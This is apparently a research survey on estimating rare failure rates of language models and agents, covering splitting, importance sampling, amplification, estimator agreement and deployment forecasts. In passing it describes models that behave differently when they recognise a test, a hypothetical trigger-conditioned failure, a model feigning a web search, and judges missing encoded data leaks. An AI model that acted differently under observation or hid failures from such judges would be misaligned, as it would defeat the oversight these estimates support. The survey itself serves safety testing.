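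The proof also relies on an assumption that is false as stated. At each intermediate level, SCARCE sets the threshold so that a fixed share of the samples passes, typically a tenth, and uses that share as its estimate of the true share. The proof assumes that the true share above the threshold is always at least a tenth. But the threshold depends on random samples, so the true share is below a tenth about half the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may not be in the safe direction. They argue that their accurate estimates support the assumption, but accurate final estimates can't confirm that it holds at every level.

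The conclusion still holds if the samples at each level are independent and the threshold is the highest discarded score. The estimated share divided by the true share then averages exactly 1 over the samples that set the threshold, so Ville's inequality applies. Samples that remain close to their parents don't meet the independence condition.

For a single final estimate, the same limit follows from unbiasedness alone. An estimate that is never negative and averages p can be 20p or more at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed p. Unbiasedness doesn't limit how often the estimate falls far below p, since an unbiased estimator can return zero in nearly every run.

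### Direct counts and the limit on copying

Counting failures directly gives a true upper bound. By the rule of three, about 300,000 independent runs without a failure support a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate. This method doesn't require a progress score or any assumption about the routes to failure.

Without further assumptions, splitting cannot do much better than this, however many copies it makes. Suppose a rule turns a splitting run with n starting trajectories into a 95% upper bound, and is valid for every possible system. Failures might be extremely rare in one system, while a second system is identical except that each starting trajectory has a 1 in n chance of containing a hidden mistake that later makes failure certain.

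In the system with the mistake, p is at least 1/n. There is a 37% chance that none of the n starting trajectories contains the mistake, and the results then look exactly like those of the safer system. If the rule gave the safer system a bound below 1/n in more than about 14% of studies, it would give the system with the mistake a false bound in more than 37% × 14%, or 5%, of studies, and so would not be valid.

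A splitting run with 1,000 starting trajectories therefore usually cannot give an upper bound below one in a thousand without assumptions. A smaller upper bound requires knowledge of the system that rules out hidden routes of this kind. Lower bounds on the failure rate don't have this limit, because observed failures are evidence that a route exists.

### Limits on the variance or the weights

One useful piece of knowledge is a proven limit on the estimator's variance. Suppose the relative variance of the averaged estimate is at most v. A one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, then gives with 95% confidence

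p ≤ p̂ / (1 − √(19v)), provided that v is below 1/19.

For ten idealised runs with p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100, the averaged estimate has a relative variance v of 0.0148, and the formula gives an upper bound on p of about 2.1 times that estimate. A single run has a relative variance of 0.148, which is too large for the formula to give any bound. On the walk with the shortcut, one run with 1,000 trajectories has a relative variance of about 59, so the tester would need to average more than 1,100 runs to get a bound.

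The limit on v has to come from a proof about the system, because runs that miss the shortcut also give too small a variance.

Cérou and colleagues prove a limit of this general kind for any number of trajectories. Under their assumptions, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 6/N. Chebyshev's inequality turns this into an upper bound of p̂ + √(120/N). But reducing the added term to 10⁻⁵ would take about 1.2 trillion trajectories, compared with 300,000 for direct counting. The added term doesn't shrink with p, so the limit has no practical use for rare failures.

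For importance sampling, a limit on the weights is enough to give a valid upper bound. Suppose the tester can prove that a modified system makes every failing trajectory at least 1,000 times as likely as in the original. Every failure then has a weight of at most 0.001, so the original system's failure probability, p, is at most 0.001 times the modified system's. If 100 of 2,000 modified runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 5.9% for the modified system, and therefore about 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ for the original.

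It is hard to prove a limit on the weights of failures that nobody has seen. The weight of a language model's answer is a product over all its tokens. Even if the modification never lowers any token's probability by more than a factor of 1.01, the weight of a 1,000-token answer could be as high as 21,000. The largest weight in a sample can't replace a proven limit, because an unseen failure route may have a much larger weight.

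### Smooth scores and outer sets

A tester who knows how quickly a system's score can change as its inputs change may be able to rule out failures between the tested points. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a system with d numerical inputs between 0 and 1 that fails when its score exceeds a threshold. The score is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the change in the inputs, where L is known.

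The program divides the input space into cubes and calculates the score at the centre of each one. If that score is far enough below the threshold, no point in the cube can fail, and if it is far enough above, every point must fail. The program splits the remaining cubes into smaller ones and repeats the check. The total probability of the cubes that must fail is a lower bound on the failure probability p, and adding the probability of the undecided cubes gives an upper bound.

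In an example with one input and p = 2.08 × 10⁻³, eight score calculations show that p lies between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³. (The paper prints an upper bound of 2.5 × 10⁻³, but its input distribution gives 3.5 × 10⁻³, which also matches the gap it reports.) After 35 calculations, the interval extends less than 10⁻⁴ on either side of its centre. These bounds are certain if L is correct and the tester can calculate the probability of each cube. If the tester has to estimate those probabilities by sampling, the bounds become confidence bounds, but the sampling needs no further score calculations.

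The method becomes much weaker with more inputs. For two or more inputs, the guaranteed maximum gap between the bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), where n is the number of score calculations and d is the number of inputs. Halving it takes 512 times as many calculations with ten inputs, and about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many with the 512 activations that Parulekar and Liu's method uses. Bernard and colleagues note that the actual gap is often much smaller, but they prove that no deterministic method can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions. They do this by taking a system that never fails and adding small failure regions between the tested points without changing any calculated score. A more basic problem for agents is that changing one word of an instruction can completely change what an agent does, so a useful value of L may not exist.

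The undecided and failing cubes together form an outer set, a set that certainly contains every failure. Any upper bound on the probability of an outer set is also an upper bound on p. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* uses a neural network to learn such a set, then estimates its probability by importance sampling. Its guarantee relies on failures being monotone, meaning that if an input causes a failure, more extreme inputs do too, but text has no natural order from less to more extreme.

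An agent's permissions can define a simpler outer set. Suppose the agent can delete the database only with write access, which exactly 1 task in 1,000 grants. If the tester runs only tasks with write access and sees no deletion in 3,000 independent runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.001 for the failure probability on those tasks. Multiplying by 1/1,000 gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ for p. This bound avoids the limit on copying because the tester knows the outer set's probability rather than estimating it. It depends on the permission system having no gaps and on the share of tasks with write access being correct.

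## What does agreement between independent estimators show?

A tester without a proven limit on the weights or an outer set of known probability can still estimate the failure probability p in two different ways and compare the results. An estimate of a rare event can be wrong by almost any factor, so two estimators that are wrong for unrelated reasons should seldom give the same number.

Suppose each of two estimators is wrong, meaning off by more than a factor of three, on 20% of problems. Suppose also that two correct estimates always agree, two wrong ones agree one time in ten, and a correct one never agrees with a wrong one. If their errors are independent, both are correct on 64% of problems, and both are wrong but agree on 0.4%. When the estimators agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore about 0.6%, compared with 20% for a single estimator.

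Now suppose that half of each estimator's errors come from a shared flaw that leads both to the same wrong number. Each is still wrong on 20% of problems, but agreement reduces the chance of a wrong answer only to about 12%.

### Errors that coincide

Software engineers have measured how often supposedly independent errors coincide. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that the majority of the programs produce. Some engineers also proposed accepting a test output as correct whenever two versions agree on it.

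*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a missile-warning program on the same million random inputs. Students at two universities had written the versions separately, and a heavily tested 28th version supplied the correct answers. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. At these rates, independent errors would make two or more versions fail together on about 127 inputs. Two or more failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight failed. One version failed on 323 inputs, and one from the other university also failed on all 323, whereas independence predicts 0.3 shared failures for that pair.

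Some of the shared faults came from the same gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, though they caution that their result covers only one application.

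Rare-event estimators can have the same weakness, because a failure route that one sampler seldom finds is often hard for other samplers to find too. The estimators' code can also share faults. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment again with many versions of a program because language models write them cheaply. A tester who has one language model write several estimators should check for shared mistakes before treating the estimators as independent.

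### What has to differ

Two estimators can differ in several respects, and each difference reveals a different kind of error.

| What differs | Error the comparison can reveal | Error both can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Chance error in one run | Bias, and failures too rare for either sample |
| Progress score | Copies concentrated on one route by a poor score | Failures that skip the levels of both scores |
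| Modified system used for importance sampling | Failures that one modified system rarely produces | Failures that neither produces |
| Mathematical assumption | A trend that bends, or a distribution that fits badly | Failures missing from the data behind both estimates |

Bréhier and colleagues' comparison of progress scores, for example, exposed a neglected channel, but the same comparison would usually miss the shortcut on the ten-level walk. If both estimators use the same judge and the same tasks, differences between their estimates won't reveal that the judge is mistaken or that the tasks are unrealistic.

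Agreement between two methods is better evidence when they tend to err in opposite directions, as QLD and the importance samplers did in Parulekar and Liu's tests, than when both tend to be too low. QLD's estimates tended to be too high, and the importance samplers often returned zero.

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, pass on a colleague's observation that seemingly very different algorithms can give nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth. Their paper is about the marginal likelihood, a quantity from Bayesian statistics that, like a failure probability, is a sum over far too many possibilities to add up directly.

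### Two estimates from one amplified batch

Reichherzer and colleagues get two estimates, which rest on different assumptions, from a single batch of samples. Their method requires two versions of a model, such as Qwen3-8B before and after the training on secure code. At each token, they calculate how the training changed the log-probability of every possible next token, then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction by an adjustable amount α. An α of −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the original. Larger values give amplified models that fail more often than either. They choose α by measuring how far the outputs move from the original model's, which doesn't require a judge. In the secret-token example, they chose α = 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 completions failed.

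The extrapolated estimate needs the failure rate at the chosen α and the slope of its logarithm. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts. Its relative rate of change is therefore the average of theirs, weighted by how often each text occurs among the failures. The sampled failures already occur in those proportions, so the program only has to calculate how fast each one's log-probability changes with α and take the average, s. With m failures in n runs at the chosen level α*, the estimate for a lower level β is

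P̂(β) = (m/n) × exp[−(α* − β) × s].

If s were 1.6, for example, the estimate for the trained model would be 0.121 × e^(−8.8), or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

The reweighted estimate applies ordinary importance sampling to the same batch, with the amplified model as the modified system. Unlike extrapolation, it doesn't need the logarithm of the failure rate to follow a straight line from α* to β, but the batch must contain the failures that matter at β.

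Reichherzer and colleagues compared the extrapolated estimates with separate direct counts on 41 targets, each a combination of a task and a model version. Of these, 29 used short expressions and 12 used whole functions from CWEval, a public set of coding tasks with security tests. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count on 37 targets. Typical errors were 36% on the expressions and 39% on the functions.

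The 41 targets include only those with at least five failures in the direct count, so the result is little evidence about rarer failures. They also exclude two targets on which more than half of the amplified batch failed. For those two, extrapolation would have been 11 and 71 times too high, while the reweighted estimates were within 6% of the direct counts. Reichherzer and colleagues now reject batches that fail this often, but they added that rule after drawing the direct counts for these two targets. Comparing the extrapolated and reweighted estimates would have caught both errors without the rule.

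### Agreement on a wrong value

The table shows the five CWEval targets on which at least one estimate was off by more than a factor of three. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match. The second reweighted estimate uses a different amplification level, chosen by applying a criterion from Angell and colleagues to a judged pilot sample. The last column is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared in the amplified samples.

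| Target | Direct count | Extrapolated | Reweighted, same batch | Reweighted, other level | Failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, training step 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0% |
| YAML, step 8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 | 0% |
| YAML, step 9 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 12% |
| Signed tokens, step 6 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 | 61% |
| Encryption, step 7 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 90% |

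On the first target, the two reweighted estimates differ by only 23%, but both are more than 60 times too low. The amplified samples contained none of the 21 programs included in the direct count. The second estimate used a different amplification level, but it moved the model in the same direction and so missed the same failures. The extrapolated estimate is about 100 times higher than the reweighted estimate from the same batch, so comparing them would have revealed the problem.

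On the YAML task at step 9, all three estimates are at least eight times too low. The direct count has only eight failures, but even at the lower end of its 95% interval, the best estimate is 3.6 times too low. The task is to convert a file from YAML, and the training taught the model to use a safe loading function. Amplifying failures by reversing the training therefore mostly increased use of the unsafe function. But in all eight failures that remained in the direct count, the model used the safe function and then failed to catch an error it raises on malicious files.

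A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example of the same problem. A model insults users by calling them a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, so the total rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Amplification makes only "numbskull" more common. Suppose it reaches 10% of answers. A batch of 1,000 answers then has a 99% chance of containing no "buffoon". If the "numbskull" trend is straight, extrapolating it gives 10⁻⁶. Reweighting the roughly 100 "numbskull" answers by 10⁻⁵ each also gives 10⁻⁶. The two estimates agree, but both are 11 times too low.

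The reason is visible in an exact formula that Reichherzer and colleagues derive for the gap between their two estimates:

ln(reweighted / extrapolated) = bend + weight error + (α* − β) × slope error.

The bend is the logarithm of the true rate divided by the rate on the true straight line. The weight error is the logarithm of the sampled failures' average weight divided by its correct value. In the insult example, the true rate is 11 times the rate on the line, so the bend is ln 11. The average weight is one eleventh of its correct value, so the weight error is −ln 11, and the two cancel. The failure count m doesn't appear in the formula because both estimates contain it. If the judge counts too many amplified answers as failures, both estimates can be too high by the same factor.

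Bootstrap intervals could not reveal the missing failures either, as Reichherzer and colleagues warn, because every redrawn batch contains only kinds of failure found in the original batch. For the first target in the table, the interval for the reweighted estimate runs from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. For YAML at step 9, the interval for the extrapolated estimate runs from 0.06 to 0.26 times the direct count.

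If a missing failure does appear once, the reweighted estimate can jump far above the truth. In the insult example, a single "buffoon" has a weight of about 1 and raises the estimate to about 10⁻³. The reweighted estimate for YAML at step 8 is 11 times the count for a similar reason.

### Estimates with other assumptions

Pernice and Aranguri's logit-path extrapolation uses several batches instead of one. They blend Qwen 3 4B with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, and fit a straight line only to the blends that comply less than half the time. Comparing this estimate with one from a different amplification direction can reveal failures that one of the directions rarely produces. The comparison is a weaker check on the straight-line assumption, which both methods make.

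Their published test also doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are. It used harmful requests that the model never complied with in 100 runs, and measured how well the method separated requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never did. The method matched naive Monte Carlo while using up to 30 times fewer runs. But the score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high.

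A method that draws no samples would make a more independent comparison. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple neural networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their program describes each layer's activations by their averages, covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution. It calculates how these quantities change from layer to layer, through to the output.

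In the rare-event test, the event was an internal value above 3 in a network 256 units wide. For probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, the method had a relative error below 30% while using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. That many samples would almost always contain no events. The method's errors come from leaving out higher-order terms, not from random sampling.

So far, however, the method can't check an estimate for a working agent. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights, and training gives the weights structure that the method doesn't account for. The method also needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs.

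In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains why methods that examine a network's internals could still be valuable. Suppose a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, a tester needs inputs that convincingly appear to come from 2032, but the model may detect fake ones by their inconsistencies. Several estimators that rely on such inputs could therefore agree on a rate near zero. Hilton hopes that analysing the network itself would reveal the condition that triggers the failure.

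### Bracketing the value from two sides

Grosse and colleagues' bidirectional Monte Carlo method produces two estimates that tend to err in opposite directions. The first is an ordinary unbiased estimate, which is rarely far too high.

The second is rarely far too low, because it starts from a failure drawn from the unmodified system. In the simplest version, the tester adds this failure to a batch from a modified system, gives every failure its importance weight, and averages over the whole batch to get an estimate, U. On average, 1/U is no higher than 1/p. By the same reasoning that limits an unbiased estimator's overestimates, U has at most a 5% chance of being p/20 or lower, so 20U is a 95% upper bound on p. The bound holds however poorly the modified system covers the failures, although poor coverage can make it very high.

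In the insult example, a genuine insult is "buffoon" 10 times out of 11. Adding "buffoon" to the batch raises U to about 10⁻³, a thousand times the ordinary estimate, which exposes the problem. One time in 11 it is "numbskull", and both estimates are again about 10⁻⁶.

The drawback is the number of runs needed to find a genuine failure. Finding one insult takes about 91,000 ordinary runs on average, and by then a direct count usually gives a tighter upper bound. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* applies two-sided bounds to toxic stories, where finding one genuine example can take hundreds of thousands of samples. With a learned sampler, the paper's upper and lower bounds were close.

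The method is therefore most useful where genuine failures are easy to obtain. Grosse and colleagues use simulated data because the simulation supplies a genuine example. A tester can get one from a planted failure by triggering it in the correct proportions. On a real agent, a failure reported by users could serve as the example, but only if it is a random draw from the failures that occur under the stated conditions. It may not be, because users are more likely to report failures that are easy to notice.

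### A test on the log scale

To compare two estimates, the tester needs to choose a tolerance f, such as a factor of two or three, before seeing them. Let D be ln(p̂₁/p̂₂), and let s₁ and s₂ be the relative standard errors of the two estimates. If the samples are independent, the standard error of D is approximately s_D = √(s₁² + s₂²), as in the comparison with a brute-force reference.

The tester then asks two separate questions:

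- **Do the estimates differ by more than chance explains?** They do, at the 5% level, if D is more than 1.96 s_D from zero.
- **Do they agree within a factor of f?** The data support this at the 5% level only if the whole range D ± 1.64 s_D lies between −ln f and ln f.

Suppose the estimates are 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 1.5. If each has a standard error of 40%, the range for the true ratio is 0.6 to 3.8. That range includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance, but it also extends past 3, so the estimates don't show agreement within a factor of three. If each has a standard error of 10%, the range is 1.2 to 1.9. The estimates then differ by more than chance would explain, but they agree within a factor of two, which may be close enough for the decision.

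When both estimates come from one batch, their errors are correlated, so the formula for s_D is wrong. The tester should instead redraw the whole batch many times, recalculate both estimates each time, and use the spread of D as s_D. With repeated runs, the tester should average the estimates before taking logarithms.

The 12 CWEval targets show how well a simple version of this test works. The extrapolated and reweighted estimates from the same batch differed by more than a factor of three on four targets. The extrapolated estimate was within 31% of the direct count on three of these and five times too high on the fourth. The two estimates agreed within a factor of three on the other eight targets, and on seven of those the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of two of the direct count. On the eighth, YAML at step 9, the estimates differed by a factor of 2.9 and both were far too low.

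Disagreement therefore shows that at least one estimate has a larger error than its standard error suggests, but not which one. Averaging the two would hide the problem. A better response is to measure the failure rate at levels between α* and the target to see whether the line bends, and to read the failures with the largest weights. Choosing the higher estimate is more cautious, but it doesn't give an upper bound, since the highest estimate for YAML at step 9 was an eighth of the true rate.

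Agreement rules out errors that would have moved the two estimates apart by more than the tolerance. It doesn't justify a narrower confidence interval, and it can't support an assurance claim without an argument that the estimators don't both miss the same kinds of failure.

Ordinary runs need no amplification, so a modest number of them can test for some of these blind spots. Both reweighted estimates for encryption at step 10 were about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If those estimates were right, 10,000 ordinary runs would have about a 2% chance of containing a failure. At the directly counted rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, the chance is 70%, so a single failure would be strong evidence that both estimates were too low.

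## Do results on small tasks carry over to real agents?

The tests described so far involve language models that write a single token, a short text, an answer or a piece of code. No published study appears to have checked a rare-event estimator against a known failure rate on an agent that makes many tool calls. Yang and colleagues cite deleted databases and leaked data as motivation, but they test their method on words in outputs of 10 to 50 tokens because nobody knows the true rates of realistic failures.

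| Work | Model | Output | Rarest event with a usable reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 1 to 4 layers | One token | 10⁻⁹ |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2, 2.6 billion parameters | 10 tokens | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyStories, 33 million parameters | A short story | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | An expression or function | A few times 10⁻⁵ |
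| Kim and colleagues | Three models, including gpt-oss-20b | Answers to a maths problem | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 billion parameters | An answer to a harmful request | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |

The rarest events in the table occur in the shortest outputs. Eshra and colleagues studied answers of up to 100,000 tokens, but each was a single answer to a random prompt. The closest work on runs with many steps is about robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses importance sampling for a robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, and multiplies the corrections from every step. Many of an agent's tools can't be restarted from any state, as a simulated robot can.

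The claim that results on these tasks carry over to agents therefore depends on argument, but experiments can test parts of that argument. For each difference between the test task and the agent, a tester can change only that feature in a task with a known failure rate, keep the failure rate fixed, and see whether the estimator's error grows.

### Forecasts compared with later outcomes

Jones and colleagues checked their extrapolation by treating 100 to 1,000 queries as the evaluation and 10,000 to 90,000 others from the same source as the deployment. Across all settings, 72% of their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72%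 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries' scores.

Jones and colleagues only simulated deployment, at a scale at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. The power-seeking actions they studied were answers to questions with two options, and they acknowledge that a model might behave differently in open-ended situations. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but in one of their applications the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

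*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, compares forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with its behaviour in real use. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A language model judge checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the newer model's release, the same judge checked its real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

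Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. Forecasts that were all ten times too low would also have a perfect correlation with the observed rates, so the size of the errors is more informative. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

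The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts were closer to the actual rates than an assumption of no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were no better on average. They did better where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and were closer in 8 of those 11 cases.

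Williams and colleagues counted failures, so their study tests how well simulated results carry over to real use, but not how well a rare-event estimator works. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. To catch such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and reweighting the results, but the forecast would then contain the estimator's error as well as the simulation's. If the simulation is off by a factor of five and the estimator by a factor of ten in the same direction, the forecast is off by a factor of 50.

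### Longer runs and larger models

Long runs are especially difficult for importance sampling because a run's weight is the product of one factor per token. In a rough model where the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the relative variance of the weight after L tokens is about e^(0.01L) − 1. This is 0.65 for 50 tokens and 22,000 for 1,000. According to Williams and colleagues, a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls, so it can be much longer than 1,000 tokens.

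The available measurements cover too short a range of output lengths to show whether this happens. Yang and colleagues tested a trained sampler on GPT-2 Small, using events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. To get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, the sampler needed about 350 samples for 10-token outputs, 255 for 30-token outputs and 1,100 for 50-token outputs.

Splitting doesn't have this problem, because the original model writes every token. But its progress score has to stay informative over the whole run. A tester could check this by taking the planted failure with five random triggers and increasing the ordinary work between triggers from 10 tool calls to 100, then 1,000.

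The evidence on model size is similarly limited. At the same output length, Yang and colleagues' sampler needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 Small. They suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be partly responsible, but two models are too few to separate the effects of size and vocabulary. A better test would compare several sizes of one model family with a shared vocabulary, using events that are equally rare in each model.

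*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) argues that model size is not a limitation, since the same theory applies to every model. Each of its main estimates used about a billion tokens from a story-writing model with eight million parameters. According to a usage figure cited in the paper, Google's Gemini processes that many tokens in a few seconds. This shows that a large developer has enough computing capacity to use the method, but not that the method would be as accurate on a larger model.

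### Services that cannot be reset

Splitting requires restoring an agent's complete state for every copy. A program can do this for files, but it cannot unsend an email or give each copy its own version of a live payment system. *FIRE* (2026), which covers testing ordinary software against live services, distinguishes services that engineers can isolate from those they can only monitor. Only isolated services are suitable for splitting, because on a shared service one copy's actions would change what the other copies see.

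Testers often replace real services with imitations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test of customer-service agents in which tools that would change records return invented responses, so the test leaves out side effects, delays and lasting changes. An imitation can also change what counts as a failure. *Lumen-bench* (2026) reports 1,602 deleted files in its simulated tests, but some of its imitation tools record an attempt without checking whether the target exists. The figure is therefore a count of attempts, which may outnumber real deletions.

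Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 runs of a coding agent used inside OpenAI. The imitator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model then compared real and simulated final turns. It picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator lacked this access, the rate was 11.6%. However, the researchers had repeatedly tuned the imitator against the same judging model.

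The same agent misbehaved at similar rates with imitated tools and in real internal use. This is the closest published result to a validation on tool-using agents, but it again relies on counting failures. Even if none of the 120,000 runs had failed, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The imitation may also be least accurate for rare failures, because a run with a rare failure often takes a very different path from the original run. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less helpful in such cases.

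A tester could check this by running the same task against an imitation and against a service that can be reset, then comparing how often the agent comes close to failing in each. For splitting, the tester should also restore one saved state many times and check that the copies continue the same way as ordinary runs that reach that state.

Some harm appears only after the run has ended. An agent might disable a backup, and nobody loses data until a disk fails a month later. Williams and colleagues judged only the final reply in each conversation, so their rates leave out such delayed harm. One remedy is to count the mistake itself as the failure, if the judge can recognise it. Another is to keep the test environment running, advance its clock, and judge it again. To test an estimator, the designer can plant a mistake at a known rate and vary the delay before the harm.

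### Different inputs and recognisable tests

Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. For GPT-5.4, they separated the error due to older conversations from the error due to the simulated environment. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 instead of 21.

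These results are encouraging for chat, but they come from successive versions of one product. A small change in the inputs can matter much more for rare failures. Suppose all failures come from one kind of task, which makes up 1 in 100,000 tasks. If its share rises to 1 in 10,000, the failure probability rises tenfold, although more than 99.98% of tasks are unchanged. For failures common enough to count, a partial check is to compare an estimate made from last month's tasks with this month's count.

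The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own earlier conversations and runs as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates for simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. Identifying tests when asked doesn't show that the model behaves differently in them. But in conventional alignment tests, discussion of the oversight process appeared in the model's reasoning in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% in real use.

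If the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a perfect estimator will give the failure rate of an agent that knows it is being tested, and more samples won't correct this. The tester can check for this by giving the agent the same opportunity to fail in an obvious test and in a realistic setting, then comparing the failure rates. Planted failures need this check too, because a strange marker or an artificial task could reveal the test.

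### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless runs. In 100 million runs, there are about 100 real failures and 1,000 false alarms, so about 10 in 11 flagged runs are harmless. An estimator that perfectly measures how often the judge flags a run will return 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 11 times the true failure probability.

In general, if the judge catches a share s of real failures and flags a share f of harmless runs, the flagged rate is

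q = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

This correction requires a very accurate value of f. In the example, a 1% error in f changes the corrected estimate by 10%. Measuring f to within 1% takes about 10,000 false alarms, which requires about a billion runs known to be harmless.

Splitting makes the problem harder to notice, because it steers runs towards whatever the judge mistakes for failure. If the progress score comes from the same judge, an agent deleting temporary files may score as high as one deleting the database, and the program will copy both. The weights keep the estimate of the flagged rate unbiased, but most of the computation may go to harmless runs. A person can review the final flagged runs and add up the weights of only the real failures. With 110 equally weighted flagged runs, about ten would be real failures on average, so the relative standard error would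 be at least 32%.

Yang and colleagues recommend separating the search signal from the definition of the failure. A search signal that also favours harmless runs wastes samples, but an accurate final judge scores those runs as zero. If the signal misses some kinds of failure, the estimator may never find them.

A judge that misses half of all failures at random halves the estimate. The error can be much larger if the judge misses a whole kind of failure, such as data leaked in an encoded web address. Splitting will then make few copies of those runs, and reviewing the flagged runs won't reveal the missed failures. Reviewing unflagged runs is also unlikely to help, because almost all of them are harmless. The tester can plant known failures of many kinds and measure how many the judge catches, but this doesn't cover kinds that nobody has thought of.

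Comparisons with deployment don't solve this problem if they use the same judge before and after release, as Williams and colleagues did. Their judge also relied on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour, and they warn that future models may reason less openly.

### Rarity and the ladder test

Even if the agent, tasks and judge all match deployment, an estimator that works at 10⁻⁴ may fail at 10⁻⁷. A ladder test checks it on progressively rarer versions of the same failure:

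1. Choose a failure that can be made rarer in steps, for example by raising a threshold or lowering a planted probability.
2. Obtain reference rates near 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. Getting about 100 failures at each step by brute force takes 100,000, one million and ten million runs.
3. Repeat the estimator at each step with the budget intended for the real estimate. Record whether the errors are too high or too low, how many estimates are zero, and how many separate failures each estimate rests on.
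4. Examine the trend before using the estimator at 10⁻⁷.

If the log errors at the three steps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, continuing the trend gives 0.6 at 10⁻⁷, or a factor of four. If they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, a straight line gives about 1.4, or a factor of 23, but if the errors keep doubling at each step, they reach 3.2, or a factor of about 1,600. Three steps are too few to tell which projection is right, so the estimator should not be used at 10⁻⁷ without a test on rarer events, such as planted failures with exact probabilities.

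Dorman and colleagues' sampler returned zero for the three rarest events in Yang and colleagues' tests. At each step, it cuts the current text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new text by a rule that favours higher scores, and corrects for this preference at the end. Dorman and colleagues used it to study how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They had no independent figures to check the rarest results against, and some of those estimates changed by nearly their full size when they doubled the number of steps.

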